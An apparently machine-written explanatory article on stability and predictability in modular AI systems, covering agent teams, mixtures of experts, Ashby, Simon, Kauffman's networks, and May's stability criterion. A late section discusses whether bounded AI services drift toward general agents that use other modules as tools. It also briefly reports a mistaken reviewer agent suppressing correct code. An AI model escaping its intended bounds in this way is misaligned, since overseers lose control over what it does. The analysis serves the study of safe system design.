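# Stability and predictability of AI systems built from loosely connected modules

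## What it means for a system of modules to be stable or predictable

Many AI systems consist of separate parts that exchange only a limited amount of information. Some are teams of language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read messages, write text and operate tools. The agents hand work to one another. Others are single neural networks in which only some of the components run on any given input. A module is a part of such a system that has its own internal state or function and affects other parts only through defined inputs and outputs. Coupling is any influence, intended or not, of one module's output on another module's behaviour. Modular designs are attractive largely because developers can write, test and replace each module by itself. Testing each module by itself does not show whether the assembled system will settle into steady behaviour or do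 things its builders could not foresee. Most of the terms for discussing this come from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

### Two systems built from modules

Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) ran a small software team made of agents in *Agents with Feelings?*. A planner reads a programming problem and writes a plan in ordinary language. An implementer turns the problem and the plan into code. The system runs that code against public tests. A reviewer is given the code and the test results, and either accepts the code or sends back comments for the implementer to use in a revision, for at most three rounds. Anthropic has built a similar trio of planner, generator and evaluator for coding sessions that last several hours. *AgentForge* (2026) defines the roles as mathematical functions, which makes the boundaries between them exact. The planner takes the task, some stored memory and snippets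 of the existing code, and returns a list of steps. The coder receives the description of one step and the file it has to change, if there is one.

The other kind of system is a neural network made of sub-networks, usually a mixture of experts. Suppose one layer holds eight sub-networks, called experts, and a small router. For each token (a word or part of one), the router scores the experts and sends the token to the two with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs and passes the sum on. Experts in the same layer exchange nothing directly, but they are still coupled because an expert's output changes what the next layer's router receives, and therefore which experts run there.

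### State, update rule and attractor

The state of a system is what one has to know about it now to work out what it does next. The update rule turns the present state into the next one, u(t+1) = F(u(t)), and the succession of states is a trajectory. In a layered network, each step is a layer, and the state is the set of numbers that represent the tokens at that depth. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats ordinary language models this way and notes that the trajectory ends after between six and about a hundred layers, so concepts that concern the long run need finite-time substitutes. The same difficulty applies to mixtures of experts.

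In a team of agents, the state is mostly text, such as the plan, the code and the comments so far. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes the update rule as the language model combined with a procedure that determines whether new text replaces the old, is added to the end of it or goes into a summary. Instructions are also part of the rule, so changing them can change the behaviour even when the model and the wiring stay the same. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a model repeatedly fed its own output settled down when instructed to paraphrase and kept wandering when instructed to negate. Ding and colleagues kept the wiring of their coding team fixed and changed only the personality and emotion in the agents' descriptions. Between the best and worst profiles shared by a whole team, the share of problems solved differed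 by 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

An attractor is a state, a cycle or a bounded set of states that a system approaches and then stays in. The simplest is a fixed point, a state that the system's update rule maps to itself. A cycle is a sequence of states that repeats, as when two agents keep undoing each other's edits. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. An attractor is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. For a fixed point, the standard test uses the Jacobian matrix, which lists how much each component of the next state changes when each component of the present state changes slightly. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks disturbances in particular directions. Small disturbances die out if the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues,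 is below one.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) applies a version of the test to large populations of agents that choose between two words. The fixed points are the states in which all the agents' memories hold only the same word. For most combinations of model and word pair, one or both of these states are stable. When both are stable, the starting state determines which word the population settles on.

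That calculation works because the state there is a short list of fractions. By contrast, a conversation that only grows never returns to an earlier state, so a claim about its attractors is, as Farid says, really a claim about the recent part of the text. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) states that nobody has access to the true state space of a deployed language-model system, so it presents its own discussion of attractors as interpretation, not as a theorem. The definitions are exact for small models such as the one below and approximate for teams of agents.

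### Two modules, with and without a loop

Let each module's state be a single number, its deviation from normal working. Left alone, a module keeps 80 per cent of its deviation at each step, so that about a tenth remains after ten steps. Now let module A influence module B:

a(t+1) = 0.8a(t)

b(t+1) = 0.8b(t) + 0.3a(t)

Both eigenvalues are 0.8, so the pair is stable. If a disturbance moves A one unit away from zero, A's deviation shrinks from the start, while B's grows to about 0.61 on the fourth and fifth steps and then shrinks.

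Let B influence A in return, with the same strength:

a(t+1) = 0.8a(t) + 0.3b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.8b(t) + 0.3a(t)

Adding the two lines shows that the sum of the deviations is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 at every step, and subtracting them shows that the difference is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. These two factors are the eigenvalues, and the pair is unstable because one of them exceeds one. The same knock of one unit leaves both modules more than five units from normal after 25 steps. An engineer who tested each module alone would still measure a factor of 0.8, because neither module's own behaviour has changed.

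The sign of the coupling matters as well. If A pushes B up by 0.3 and B pushes A down by 0.3, the eigenvalues become a complex pair with absolute value 0.85, and disturbances swing back and forth as they die away. A reviewer is meant to provide this kind of corrective coupling, but it does so only as long as its corrections are in the right direction.

The linear rule applies only near one fixed point, and no real system grows by 10 per cent a step for ever. An unstable system moves away from that point until the rule no longer applies. The system may then settle at another fixed point, enter a cycle or behave more irregularly, or an outside limit may stop it, as the cap of three revision rounds does.

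### A chain can be stable and still magnify errors

Now suppose ten modules form a chain in which each influences only the next, and the first receives an input that is wrong by a constant amount e. The first module's deviation x settles where x = 0.8x + 0.3e, which gives x = 0.3e/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5e. Each later module also multiplies the error it receives by 1.5, so after ten modules the error is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times its original size.

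All ten eigenvalues are still 0.8, so the chain is stable, and every module drifts back to normal once the input is corrected. An input error that lasts one step reaches the tenth module at no more than 1.7 times its original size, about 45 steps later, and then disappears. Stability describes what happens after a disturbance stops. While the disturbance lasts, the size of the deviation depends on the gain, which is the largest factor by which a module can magnify a disturbance between its input and its output. The gain here is 1.5. If the coupling were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the gain would be 0.5, and ten modules would reduce the error to a thousandth of its original size.

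For agents, a persistent error is the realistic case, because a plan that misreads the problem stays in front of the implementer in every round. One reason *Review Beats Planning* (2026) gives for changing the order of work is that advice on how to solve a problem can mislead the model that writes the code. Instead, the coder writes first, a second model looks for bugs, and the coder makes one round of fixes. This creates a return path along which a mistake can be removed, but it also adds a loop. Agents are not linear, however, and a coder that ignores a bad plan has a gain near zero for that error.

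Connecting the last module's output back to the first turns the chain of ten into a ring. The spectral radius becomes 1.1, as in the two-way pair, and a change that was magnified only until it reached the tenth module now returns to the first and is magnified again. The added connection changes the topology, which is the pattern of which modules send output to which. It barely changes the coupling density, the share of possible connections that exist (9 of 90 in the chain, 10 of 90 in the ring), and it doesn't change the coupling strength, which is how much a change in one module's output changes the module that receives it.

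*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in networked control, combines all these quantities in one equation. The change in each subsystem is the sum of its own dynamics, its control input, an outside disturbance and a term for each neighbour, with a weight on each connection. Density is the number of nonzero weights. Strength depends on the size of the weights and on how steeply the interaction responds.

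Loops also make a system harder to explain. In a chain of modules, one can trace a fault upstream to its source. Stein and Raidl (2026) observe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that feedback blurs the causal order, because the parts that constrain others also respond to the behaviour they constrain.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

Chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour of a deterministic system in which tiny differences grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate (if positive) or converge (if negative). The two-way pair above has a positive exponent, ln 1.1 or about 0.1 per step, but is not chaotic because it grows without bound. Chaos requires a nonlinear rule that stretches small differences and folds the trajectory back into a bounded region.

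The textbook example of chaos is the logistic map, x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), a simple model of how a population changes from one generation to the next. Stein and Raidl start it at 0.51 and at 0.52. After ten steps the values are 0.530 and 0.996. The map's Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, which means that a small gap doubles at each step on average. A gap of 0.01 takes about seven steps to become as large as the whole range, and a gap of one millionth takes about twenty. Measuring the starting value ten thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by about thirteen steps.

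The concept of chaos needs care when applied to AI systems, for two reasons. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines chaotic systems as deterministic, but a language model usually picks its next word partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge through sampling alone, without chaos. Second, the Lyapunov exponent describes how infinitely small differences grow or shrink on average over infinite time. Stein and Raidl do not treat a positive exponent as necessary for sensitive dependence, because differences of ordinary size may grow quickly over a short period whatever the long-run average is. The ten-module chain is a mild example, since its exponent is negative but a brief error is still larger at the end of the chain than at the start.

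### Stable, predictable and correct

A system is predictable if someone can forecast its behaviour, to a stated accuracy, from what they know beforehand. An unstable system can still be predictable. The two-way pair is unstable, but anyone who knows the rule and the starting values can compute its 25th step. Stability does not guarantee predictability either. Farid shows a driven oscillator with two stable resting motions whose basins interlock in ever finer bands. Near the boundary, nobody can in practice measure the start precisely enough to predict which motion the oscillator will reach.

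Some forecasts are possible even when a system is chaotic. Nobody can predict where the logistic map will be in a hundred steps from a start known to six decimal places, but its long-run average is one half for almost every start, and it spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1. Similarly, when developers train neural networks with large step sizes, the error jumps up and down from step to step, but Farid reports that an equation for the time-averaged path predicts the overall curve. The definition therefore has to state which quantity is to be forecast accurately. An operator might forecast quite well what share of tasks a coding team completes but be unable to predict what it will write for the next one.

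A stable system may have settled on a wrong answer. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) describes agents stuck at a point that is "locally stable but globally suboptimal", an idea taken from the study of human cognition, and discusses what outside push would free them. During the development of *ExecuGraph* (2026), a confident but mistaken reviewer suppressed correct code, so the designers made the reviewer's opinion advisory and let a component that runs the code against tests decide whether to accept it. The team of agents that Ding and colleagues built always stops, either because the reviewer accepts or because the rounds run out, so stopping is not evidence that the program works. They judged the result by private tests that no agent had access to.

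### Four views of what connections do

Researchers disagree about how the number, strength and kind of connections affect stability and predictability. One view is that sparse connections make a system more orderly, because most disturbances die out before they spread if each module depends on only a few others. Another view, from ecology, is that size and connection make a system less stable, because a large system with random couplings loses its stability once their number and strength together pass a threshold. Control engineers argue that designers can guarantee stability by limiting the gain around every loop. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) derives a similar condition for a model of interacting language models, which limits how strongly an agent's current prominence can affect its later share of communication. A fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that the connections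 nobody designed decide the outcome, since modules that share files, training data or an underlying model can influence one another outside the interfaces that the analysis covers.

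## The case that loosely connected parts settle down

The argument that sparse coupling makes a system orderly began with the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wanted to explain how an animal with billions of interacting nerve cells settles into stable behavior. He concluded that the cells cannot all interact with one another all the time, because such a system would take far too long to find a stable arrangement.

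### Why parts must keep their successes

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat from four electrical units that all acted on one another. Whenever a disturbance pushed the machine beyond its limits, it changed its settings at random until it reached a combination that kept it stable. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1960) considered whether a much larger system could adapt in the same way.

Suppose a system has N variables, and each has a probability p of becoming stable in any one second. If all N must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/p^N seconds. If they become stable one after another, and each stays stable while the next one varies, the average wait is N/p seconds. If they all vary at the same time, and each stays stable once it becomes stable, the average wait is a small multiple of 1/p seconds.

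Ashby considered a thousand variables, each with a probability of one half of succeeding in any given second. If all of them must succeed in the same second, this takes on average 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they settle one after another, it takes 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour. If they all search at once and each stops when it succeeds, it takes about 11 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the slowest variables.

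The chance of success per variable is the same in all three calculations, but the results differ depending on whether a variable keeps a stable setting once it reaches one. In a fully connected system, the next change anywhere else disturbs that setting. Separate modules keep their stable settings, so the system as a whole can be partly adapted, which the homeostat never was, and can continue adapting without losing progress.

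Complete separation is no use to an animal, though, because its activities have to work together for some purposes and stay independent for others. Ashby's example is a learner driver who can just about keep the car in the middle of the road, but steers towards the pavement whenever he tries to change gear. A skilled driver still coordinates his hands and feet, but changing gear no longer affects his steering.

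Ashby got both by supposing that most variables are constant most of the time. A constant variable passes on no disturbance, so the modules on either side of it are independent while it stays constant. He thought ordinary environments were like this too, since many of their variables stay constant for long periods, as the ground under a mammal usually does. He also worked out that a system of N variables, of which only k are active on average, is about as hard to stabilise as a system of k variables that are always active. He measured this difficulty by the share of all possible settings that fail.

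If each active variable has an independent one-in-two chance of being stable, a system with twenty variables always active is stable in about one combination of settings in a million. With only four active at a time, one combination in sixteen is stable for any particular group of four, although the system still has to find settings for each group that becomes active. A mixture-of-experts model that runs two of its eight experts on each token is only partly similar, because different tokens use different experts and all eight have to work.

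Ashby calculated how long a search takes, assuming from the start that changes in one module do not affect the others, so his calculation does not prove that loosely coupled systems are stable. He also noted that two modules sharing one freely varying variable are joined as effectively as if they had many connections, because each can respond to the variable's rate of change as well as its value. Two agents that exchange messages through one channel are in much the same position, because the messages can be about anything. Coupling density can therefore be very low without the modules being independent in Ashby's sense, which requires connections to be inactive most of the time.

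He also claimed that every isolated deterministic system moves towards states of equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* points out that this is too strong, because some chaotic systems wander over practically all their available states. Replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor" makes part of the claim correct, but it then no longer implies that the system comes to rest.

### Simon's watchmakers

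Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, made a similar argument about how complex things come to exist. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about a thousand parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so after an interruption he has to redo a few parts at most.

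If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The calculation contains a mistake. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, gives the corrected version. With probability p of an interruption, a watchmaker needs on average T = 1/(1 − p) tries to add a part, and every try requires all the earlier parts to be in place. The expected number of steps to assemble k parts is therefore

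S(k) = T + T·S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0.

For Tempus, with k = 1,000, this comes to about 2.3 million steps. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each subassembly and makes 111 of them, so he needs about 1,174 steps in total. The ratio is 1,973, about half of Simon's figure but still more than large enough to support the argument.

Simon also applied the idea to problem solving. In his example, a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief needs about five hundred. The arithmetic is the same as Ashby's, because the clicks let the thief keep each correct setting, just as a module can keep its success.

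The parable assumes that subassemblies are stable and that joining them doesn't upset them. That is reasonable for watches but in dispute for a team of agents, because a coder who works well alone may work badly with a particular reviewer. There is also reason for caution in applying the argument to newly designed systems. Saltzer reads Simon as arguing that hierarchical systems are the ones that survive, not that designers should begin with a hierarchy, and new computer systems have not been through any such selection. Saltzer adds that it can be very hard to find the right hierarchy among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

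### Fast inside, slow between

Simon's more precise contribution is the idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which parts interact strongly within each module and weakly between modules. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had shown that as the weak connections approach zero, the system behaves like a set of independent modules in the short run and like a much smaller system, with one variable for each module, in the long run.

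Simon explained this with a building. Its outside walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at widely different temperatures, a few hours later those within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building is at one temperature.

A small version with numbers shows why. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. At every step, a cubicle closes 25 per cent of the gap between its temperature and that of the other cubicle in its room, and 0.5 per cent of the gap to its neighbour through the wall:

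x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.25(x₂(t) − x₁(t)) + 0.005(x₃(t) − x₁(t)),

and likewise for the other three. The matrix for this system has eigenvalues 1, 0.99, 0.5 and 0.49. The eigenvalue of 1 belongs to the average temperature of the building, which never changes. Differences within a room shrink by about half at each step, while the difference between the two rooms shrinks by only 1 per cent. After ten steps, differences inside the rooms are down to about a thousandth of what they were, and the difference between the rooms is still at 90 per cent.

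From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to forecast the temperature of every cubicle. This makes prediction easier because the forecaster follows two numbers instead of four or, in a large building, one per room instead of one per cubicle. Simon put this in two propositions. In the short run, each module behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only through some aggregate of their behaviour, such as an average temperature.

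The result holds only if the links between modules are weak enough for the accuracy one wants, and Simon grants that almost no conceivable systems meet a strict standard. Weak links alone are not enough. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, found that the approximation error depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on two properties of the groups themselves. The first is how firmly each group holds together, since a group that almost falls into two halves settles slowly internally, so the separation between fast and slow breaks down. The second is the group's conditioning, meaning how far a small change in its coefficients can shift the result.

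Near-decomposability also does not by itself make a system stable. The building settles because heat flow evens out differences, but modules can instead reinforce each other's deviations. Suppose there are n modules like those in the earlier two-module example, each keeping 80 per cent of its deviation at every step. If every module pushes every other in the same direction with a strength of 0.01, the largest eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.01(n − 1). With ten modules it is 0.89, and the system is stable. With more than 21 it exceeds one, and the system is unstable even though every coupling is tiny. (The ecologist Robert May derived a related limit for couplings of random size and sign.) Stability requires the total influence on each module to stay small, and this total grows as modules are added unless each module connects to only a few others.

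Simon thought that in most natural and social systems, each part has only a few strong links to others. An employee deals mainly with one superior and a few subordinates and colleagues, and the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices. But consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy, so he had to treat it separately in the analysis. He also noted that the formal hierarchy in human organisations exists only on paper, and that real organisations have many other relations between their parts. A later commentary with the same title as his essay, *The architecture of complexity*, puts more emphasis on this point. It argues that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon's approach rests on the hope that these matter less than the ones that follow it.

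### Kauffman's random networks

Ashby and Simon both started with modules that were separate, or nearly so. In 1969 the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who was influenced by Ashby, asked how thousands of gene circuits would behave if they were connected at random. Biologists had recently discovered that genes switch one another on and off. For example, a bacterium makes the enzyme for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and no better food is available, and the circuit that controls this can be written as a short logical expression.

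His model, the random Boolean network, has N parts, each either on or off. Each part receives input from K parts chosen at random. It also has a table with a row for every possible combination of its inputs, or 2^K rows, and each row contains "on" or "off", chosen by a coin toss. With two inputs, one possible table switches a part on when its inputs agree and off when they differ. The wiring and the tables never change. All the parts update together, each taking its next state from its table.

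Such a network always ends up repeating itself. It has 2^N possible states, so it must eventually return to one it has been in before, and because the rule is deterministic, it then goes through the same sequence again. A finite network therefore cannot be chaotic in the strict sense of never repeating. Researchers who call these networks chaotic mean that small differences spread through them. We learn very little about a large network from knowing that it must repeat, because a hundred parts have about 10³⁰ possible states, and a cycle may be far too long for anyone to see it repeat.

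How far they spread depends on K. In 1986 the physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau found a way of calculating it. Take two copies of the same large network that start in slightly different states, and let x be the fraction of parts that differ between the copies. Pick any part. The chance that one of its inputs is the same in both copies is 1 − x, so the chance that all K inputs are the same is (1 − x)^K. In that case both copies read the same row of the table, and the part will be in the same state in both. Otherwise, with probability 1 − (1 − x)^K, the copies read different rows. Separate coin tosses filled those rows, so they disagree half the time. The fraction of parts that differ at the next step is therefore

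x' = (1 − (1 − x)^K)/2.

When x is small, this is approximately Kx/2. With K = 1, the differing fraction halves at every step. With K = 2, the formula becomes x' = x − x²/2, so differences still die out, but slowly. If 10 per cent of the parts differ at the start, 6.6 per cent still differ after ten steps and about 1.6 per cent after a hundred.

With K = 3, a small difference grows by about half at each step. A difference in 1 per cent of the parts grows to about 26 per cent after ten steps. The growth stops where x' = x, which for K = 3 means x² − 3x + 1 = 0, so x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. Two copies that began almost identical end up differing in about 38 per cent of their parts, and they stay that far apart because this fixed point is stable. With K = 4, the figure is about 46 per cent.

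The derivation assumes that each part's inputs are independent of one another at every step, as if someone rewired the network each time. In a network with fixed wiring, a part's inputs may share causes, so the formula is exact only for infinitely large networks. Poblanno-Balp and Gershenson (2011), in *Modular Random Boolean Networks*, note that the threshold can shift slightly in finite networks.

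The coin need not be fair. If each row of a table contains "on" with probability p, two different rows disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the threshold becomes

2p(1 − p)K = 1.

With a fair coin this gives K = 2. With p = 0.9, most rows contain the same entry, and differences die out as long as K stays below about 5.6. The left-hand side of the equation is the average number of parts that one changed part causes to change at the next step. If it is below one, a disturbance dies out, much as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

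This is the most useful form of the argument for sparse coupling because it multiplies the number of connections by their strength. If each agent in a team takes input from five others, and a change in one of those inputs changes its behavior one time in ten, the product is 0.5 and most disturbances should fade. If the agents instead react half the time, the product is 2.5 and disturbances can spread.

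It also shows that there is nothing special about having two inputs, because the figure of two comes from averaging over all sixteen possible tables for two inputs. Suppose every part instead uses the table mentioned above and switches on when its inputs agree. Changing just one input then always changes the output, so the formula becomes x' = 2x(1 − x). Small differences double at each step, and the copies end up differing in half of their parts. This network is as sparse as one in Kauffman's ordered range, but it behaves like a chaotic one.

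Results about random networks may not apply to designed ones. According to Jain in *Attractors of a Random Networked Dynamical System Have Something to Say*, Kauffman's reasoning extends a method from statistical physics. When the details of a particular system are unknown, one calculates the average over all the systems that fit what is known, and that average often describes the real system well. A property that nearly all random networks share therefore needs no special explanation when it appears in nature. But *Random Boolean Networks, Nk Networks* (2006) observes that a network without such a property was probably engineered or shaped by selection. AI systems are engineered, and a designer who has every agent respond carefully to the others has chosen a very unusual kind of network. For AI systems, the threshold is most useful for deciding what to measure, and it doesn't establish that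 any system with few connections will be orderly.

### How many steady behaviours?

Kauffman made a second claim, about the number of attractors. From simulations, he concluded that with K = 2 it grows roughly as the square root of N. A network of 10,000 parts would then have only about a hundred long-run behaviours, out of a number of states with more than 3,000 digits. He thought of each attractor as a type of cell, so a small number of attractors would explain why an organism with many genes has few cell types. (How well real gene networks fit the model is disputed.)

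This claim was wrong. Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein showed in 2003 that the average number of attractors grows faster than any power of N. Simulations that start from random states easily miss attractors with small basins, and they can miss more in larger networks. In 2011, Poblanno-Balp and Gershenson still wrote that the number grows algebraically, that is, as a power of N.

The correction doesn't change the K = 2 threshold, which concerns what happens to small differences. But it removes the reason to expect that a sparse network has only a few places to end up, which makes forecasting considerably harder. The network may recover from most small disturbances and still have so many attractors that nobody can list them or say in advance which one it will reach.

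Poblanno-Balp and Gershenson studied what changes when the network consists of modules. In their model, each module is a small random Boolean network, and a few inputs link randomly chosen parts of different modules. In most of their simulations, the whole network had 20 parts, with an average of one to four inputs per part. For each arrangement, they generated a thousand networks and ran each from a thousand starting states. To measure sensitivity, they flipped one part at the start and compared the altered copy with the original after running both for 10,000 steps.

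The threshold stayed at about two inputs per part. Above it, modular networks were less sensitive than unstructured ones with the same number of inputs, because damage in one module had few ways to spread to others. The larger the share of connections that stayed inside modules, the less sensitive the networks were. These networks had only twenty parts, so the researchers also tested networks of 400 parts. Modular wiring had a greater advantage there, though they tested only a hundred networks of each kind.

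They also offer the rule of thumb that, with fair-coin tables, damage will on average not spread from module to module if each module receives fewer than two inputs from outside, even if the modules are chaotic inside. The rule covers only the spread of damage between modules. A module with many internal connections can still behave erratically, and its output will be just as hard to predict for anything that depends on it.

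Modular wiring also increased the number of attractors. Suppose that one module can either rest in a fixed state or alternate between two states, and that a second, unconnected module can either rest or go round a cycle of three. Together they have four attractors, one for each combination. Ten unconnected modules, each with two fixed points, have 1,024 attractors together. Prediction is easier than that number suggests, because someone who knows that the modules are independent can forecast each one separately, choosing between two outcomes ten times instead of among 1,024 at once. This advantage disappears once the links between modules are strong enough for the attractor one module reaches to affect which one another reaches, because the combinations then have to be examined together.

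### From gene networks to AI services

In 1993, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel applied Kauffman's results to networks of programs that act on one another. The results appealed because a mind made of many programs has to keep working while its parts change, and Kauffman seemed to show that networks with few connections do this without anyone arranging it.

Programs differ greatly from the genes in Kauffman's model, however. A part in that model reads K bits, so for K = 2 a table of four rows describes its whole behaviour. A program with two inputs might read two books, and how strongly its output responds to a change in either one depends on what the program does. K = 2 therefore has no special significance for programs. The product of the number of connections and the chance that a change passes through each one still applies, but for programs that chance has to be measured, and it may well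 differ from one input to the next.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, sets out the best-known modern proposal for AI built from limited parts. It does not use Kauffman's work. Drexler expected advanced AI to be something more like an economy of services than the single agent, with general abilities and its own goals, that much earlier writing had assumed. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, with limited time and resources, and then delivers its result. Services can also develop new services. He called the arrangement "comprehensive AI services" because, together, the services could learn to do anything a general agent could.

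Drexler's argument is about what developers need to build and does not rest on a theorem about stability. But Ashby would have recognised one property of his services. A service that finishes its task and keeps no memory of it has no state that could drift, and it passes nothing on between tasks. Disturbances can build up only where results persist, in shared records or in the work of a client that calls the same services repeatedly. A design of this kind can therefore have many modules but few loops, and its builders would know where the loops are.

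A later proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about risks from AI takes place, was to assemble capable systems from small modules instead of training one large system. The argument for this proposal relies more on the size of the modules. A small module has fewer possible behaviours to test, but the same system needs more modules if they are smaller, and more connections between them. By the reasoning above, smaller modules are an improvement only if the number of strong connections per module stays low.

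Critics doubt that useful systems will stay divided. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems able to choose their own actions will outperform those that only answer questions, so competition will push developers towards agents. A related worry is that training will weaken the boundaries between modules. Every handover loses information that the next module could have used, and a developer can recover some of it by training all the parts together for the final result. The parts then adapt to one another, so although they may still look like modules in a diagram, nobody can replace one or test it alone with much confidence.

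Another form of the objection is that the division into modules may be real and still make little difference, because one of the modules contains a general agent. Even if the services for translation or data analysis are as narrow as Drexler wanted, something has to decide which services to call, in what order and for what purpose. If a single module does that for a whole company over months, it is hard to see how its task is bounded, and the rest of the system becomes a set of tools for it to use.

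The theory of coupling partly supports this objection, because stability depends a good deal on where the connections are. If ten of the modules that keep 80 per cent of their deviation are arranged in a star, with one exchanging influence with each of the other nine, they have 18 of the 90 possible connections. A ring, in which each module exchanges influence with its two neighbours, has 20. The star is slightly sparser, but it becomes unstable when the strength of each coupling exceeds 0.067, compared with 0.1 for the ring. Every module in a star is also within two steps of every other, and a mistake at the centre reaches all the others in one step. Simon had to treat the consumption sector separately because it occupied a similar position in the economy.

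Drexler anticipated much of this. He did not deny that people could build general agents, but he argued that anyone with the technology to build one could also build a full range of services, and that the agent would then add little of value. He also argued that planning can be divided. One system can propose plans, others can look for flaws in them, and people can choose among the results. Large human projects already work this way, and no single person understands or controls every detail. On this view, a long task does not need a long-lived agent, because it can be split into a series of shorter tasks with a decision after each.

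That is a good reply to the claim that services are not enough. It is weaker against the argument from competition, because a divided system can be adequate and still lose to a unified one that is slightly cheaper or faster. Which one wins is an empirical question, and the results of Ashby, Simon and Kauffman don't help answer it. Those results show what follows if the modules stay separate, but not whether anyone will have a reason to keep them separate.

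Teams of language-model agents don't fit either picture neatly. The agents in Ding and colleagues' coding team have separate tasks and exchange only a few kinds of message, much as Drexler envisioned. But a written description is what makes one of them a reviewer, and the language model that follows it can do much more than review. Drexler's services were meant to be narrow because of how developers built them, whereas an agent of this kind is narrow only as long as it follows its instructions.

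## The case that size and connections bring instability

The argument against large, densely connected systems also began with Ashby. In the late 1960s Mark Gardner, working under Ashby's guidance at the University of Illinois, studied what happens when parts that are stable by themselves influence one another at random. He found that larger systems need a lower coupling density to remain stable. The ecologist Robert May then derived a formula for the limit, and ecologists have argued about it for fifty years.

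### Gardner and Ashby's simulations

*Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (Gardner, 1968) describes a system of n variables by a matrix in which each entry gives the effect of one variable on the rate of change of another. The diagonal entries give each variable's effect on itself. These were random numbers between −1 and −0.1, so each variable would return to rest if the others did not affect it. The other entries were either zero, meaning no direct effect, or random numbers between −1 and 1. Gardner varied the share of nonzero entries, called the coupling density, and used a computer to apply a standard test for whether disturbances die out.

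Such a system can become unstable only if its connections form a loop. If influence runs in one direction, as in the chain of ten modules, each variable settles once the ones before it have settled, however strong the couplings are. Gardner therefore expected each added connection to raise the risk of instability, because it might close a loop.

With every possible connection present, 55 per cent of the three-variable systems tested were stable, compared with 33 per cent of those with four variables and 25 per cent of those with five. Removing connections raised these shares. Among four-variable systems, 65 per cent were stable with half the possible connections present and 97 per cent with a sixth. In systems of up to about six variables, the chance of stability changed gradually with the density of connections. In larger systems it changed more abruptly, and with ten variables it fell from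 near certainty to almost zero as density rose past about 15 per cent. The samples were small because checking a single ten-variable system took the computer more than a minute.

The table shows the density, for several system sizes, at which three quarters of Gardner's systems were stable. The last column is that density times n − 1, which is the average number of connections into each variable.

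| Variables | Density at which 75% are stable | Incoming connections per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 26% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.5 |

The density falls steadily, but the number of connections per variable hardly changes. Gardner instead thought it plausible that the critical density would level off in larger systems, perhaps at about 10 per cent, which would allow about ten connections per variable in a system of a hundred variables.

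In 1970, Gardner and Ashby published results for systems of four, seven and ten variables, and suggested that large systems in general are stable up to a critical density of connections and then suddenly become unstable. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, extended Ashby's work mathematically and concluded that the probability of stability in linear systems falls exponentially as the number of variables rises.

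### May's criterion

In 1972 May worked out what happens when the number of variables is large. Let x_i be the deviation of module i from a fixed point. Its rate of change is

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j b_ij x_j.

The term −x_i is the self-damping, which pulls the module back to normal when nothing else acts on it. Its strength is 1, which only fixes the unit of time. The number b_ij is the effect of module j on module i. It is nonzero with probability C, the coupling density, and the nonzero values are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. So σ measures coupling strength, and a coupling is as likely to push a module up as down. If n is the number of modules, a large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

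σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(nC) is greater than 1.

The square root arises because the influences on a module partly cancel. If every module deviates from normal by about the same amount, s, each module receives about nC influences with a typical size of σs. Some are positive and others negative, so their sum is typically √(nC) times as large as one of them, rather than nC times. The other modules therefore push with a strength of about σ√(nC)s, while the module's own damping pulls it back with a strength of s. The damping is stronger if σ√(nC) is below 1.

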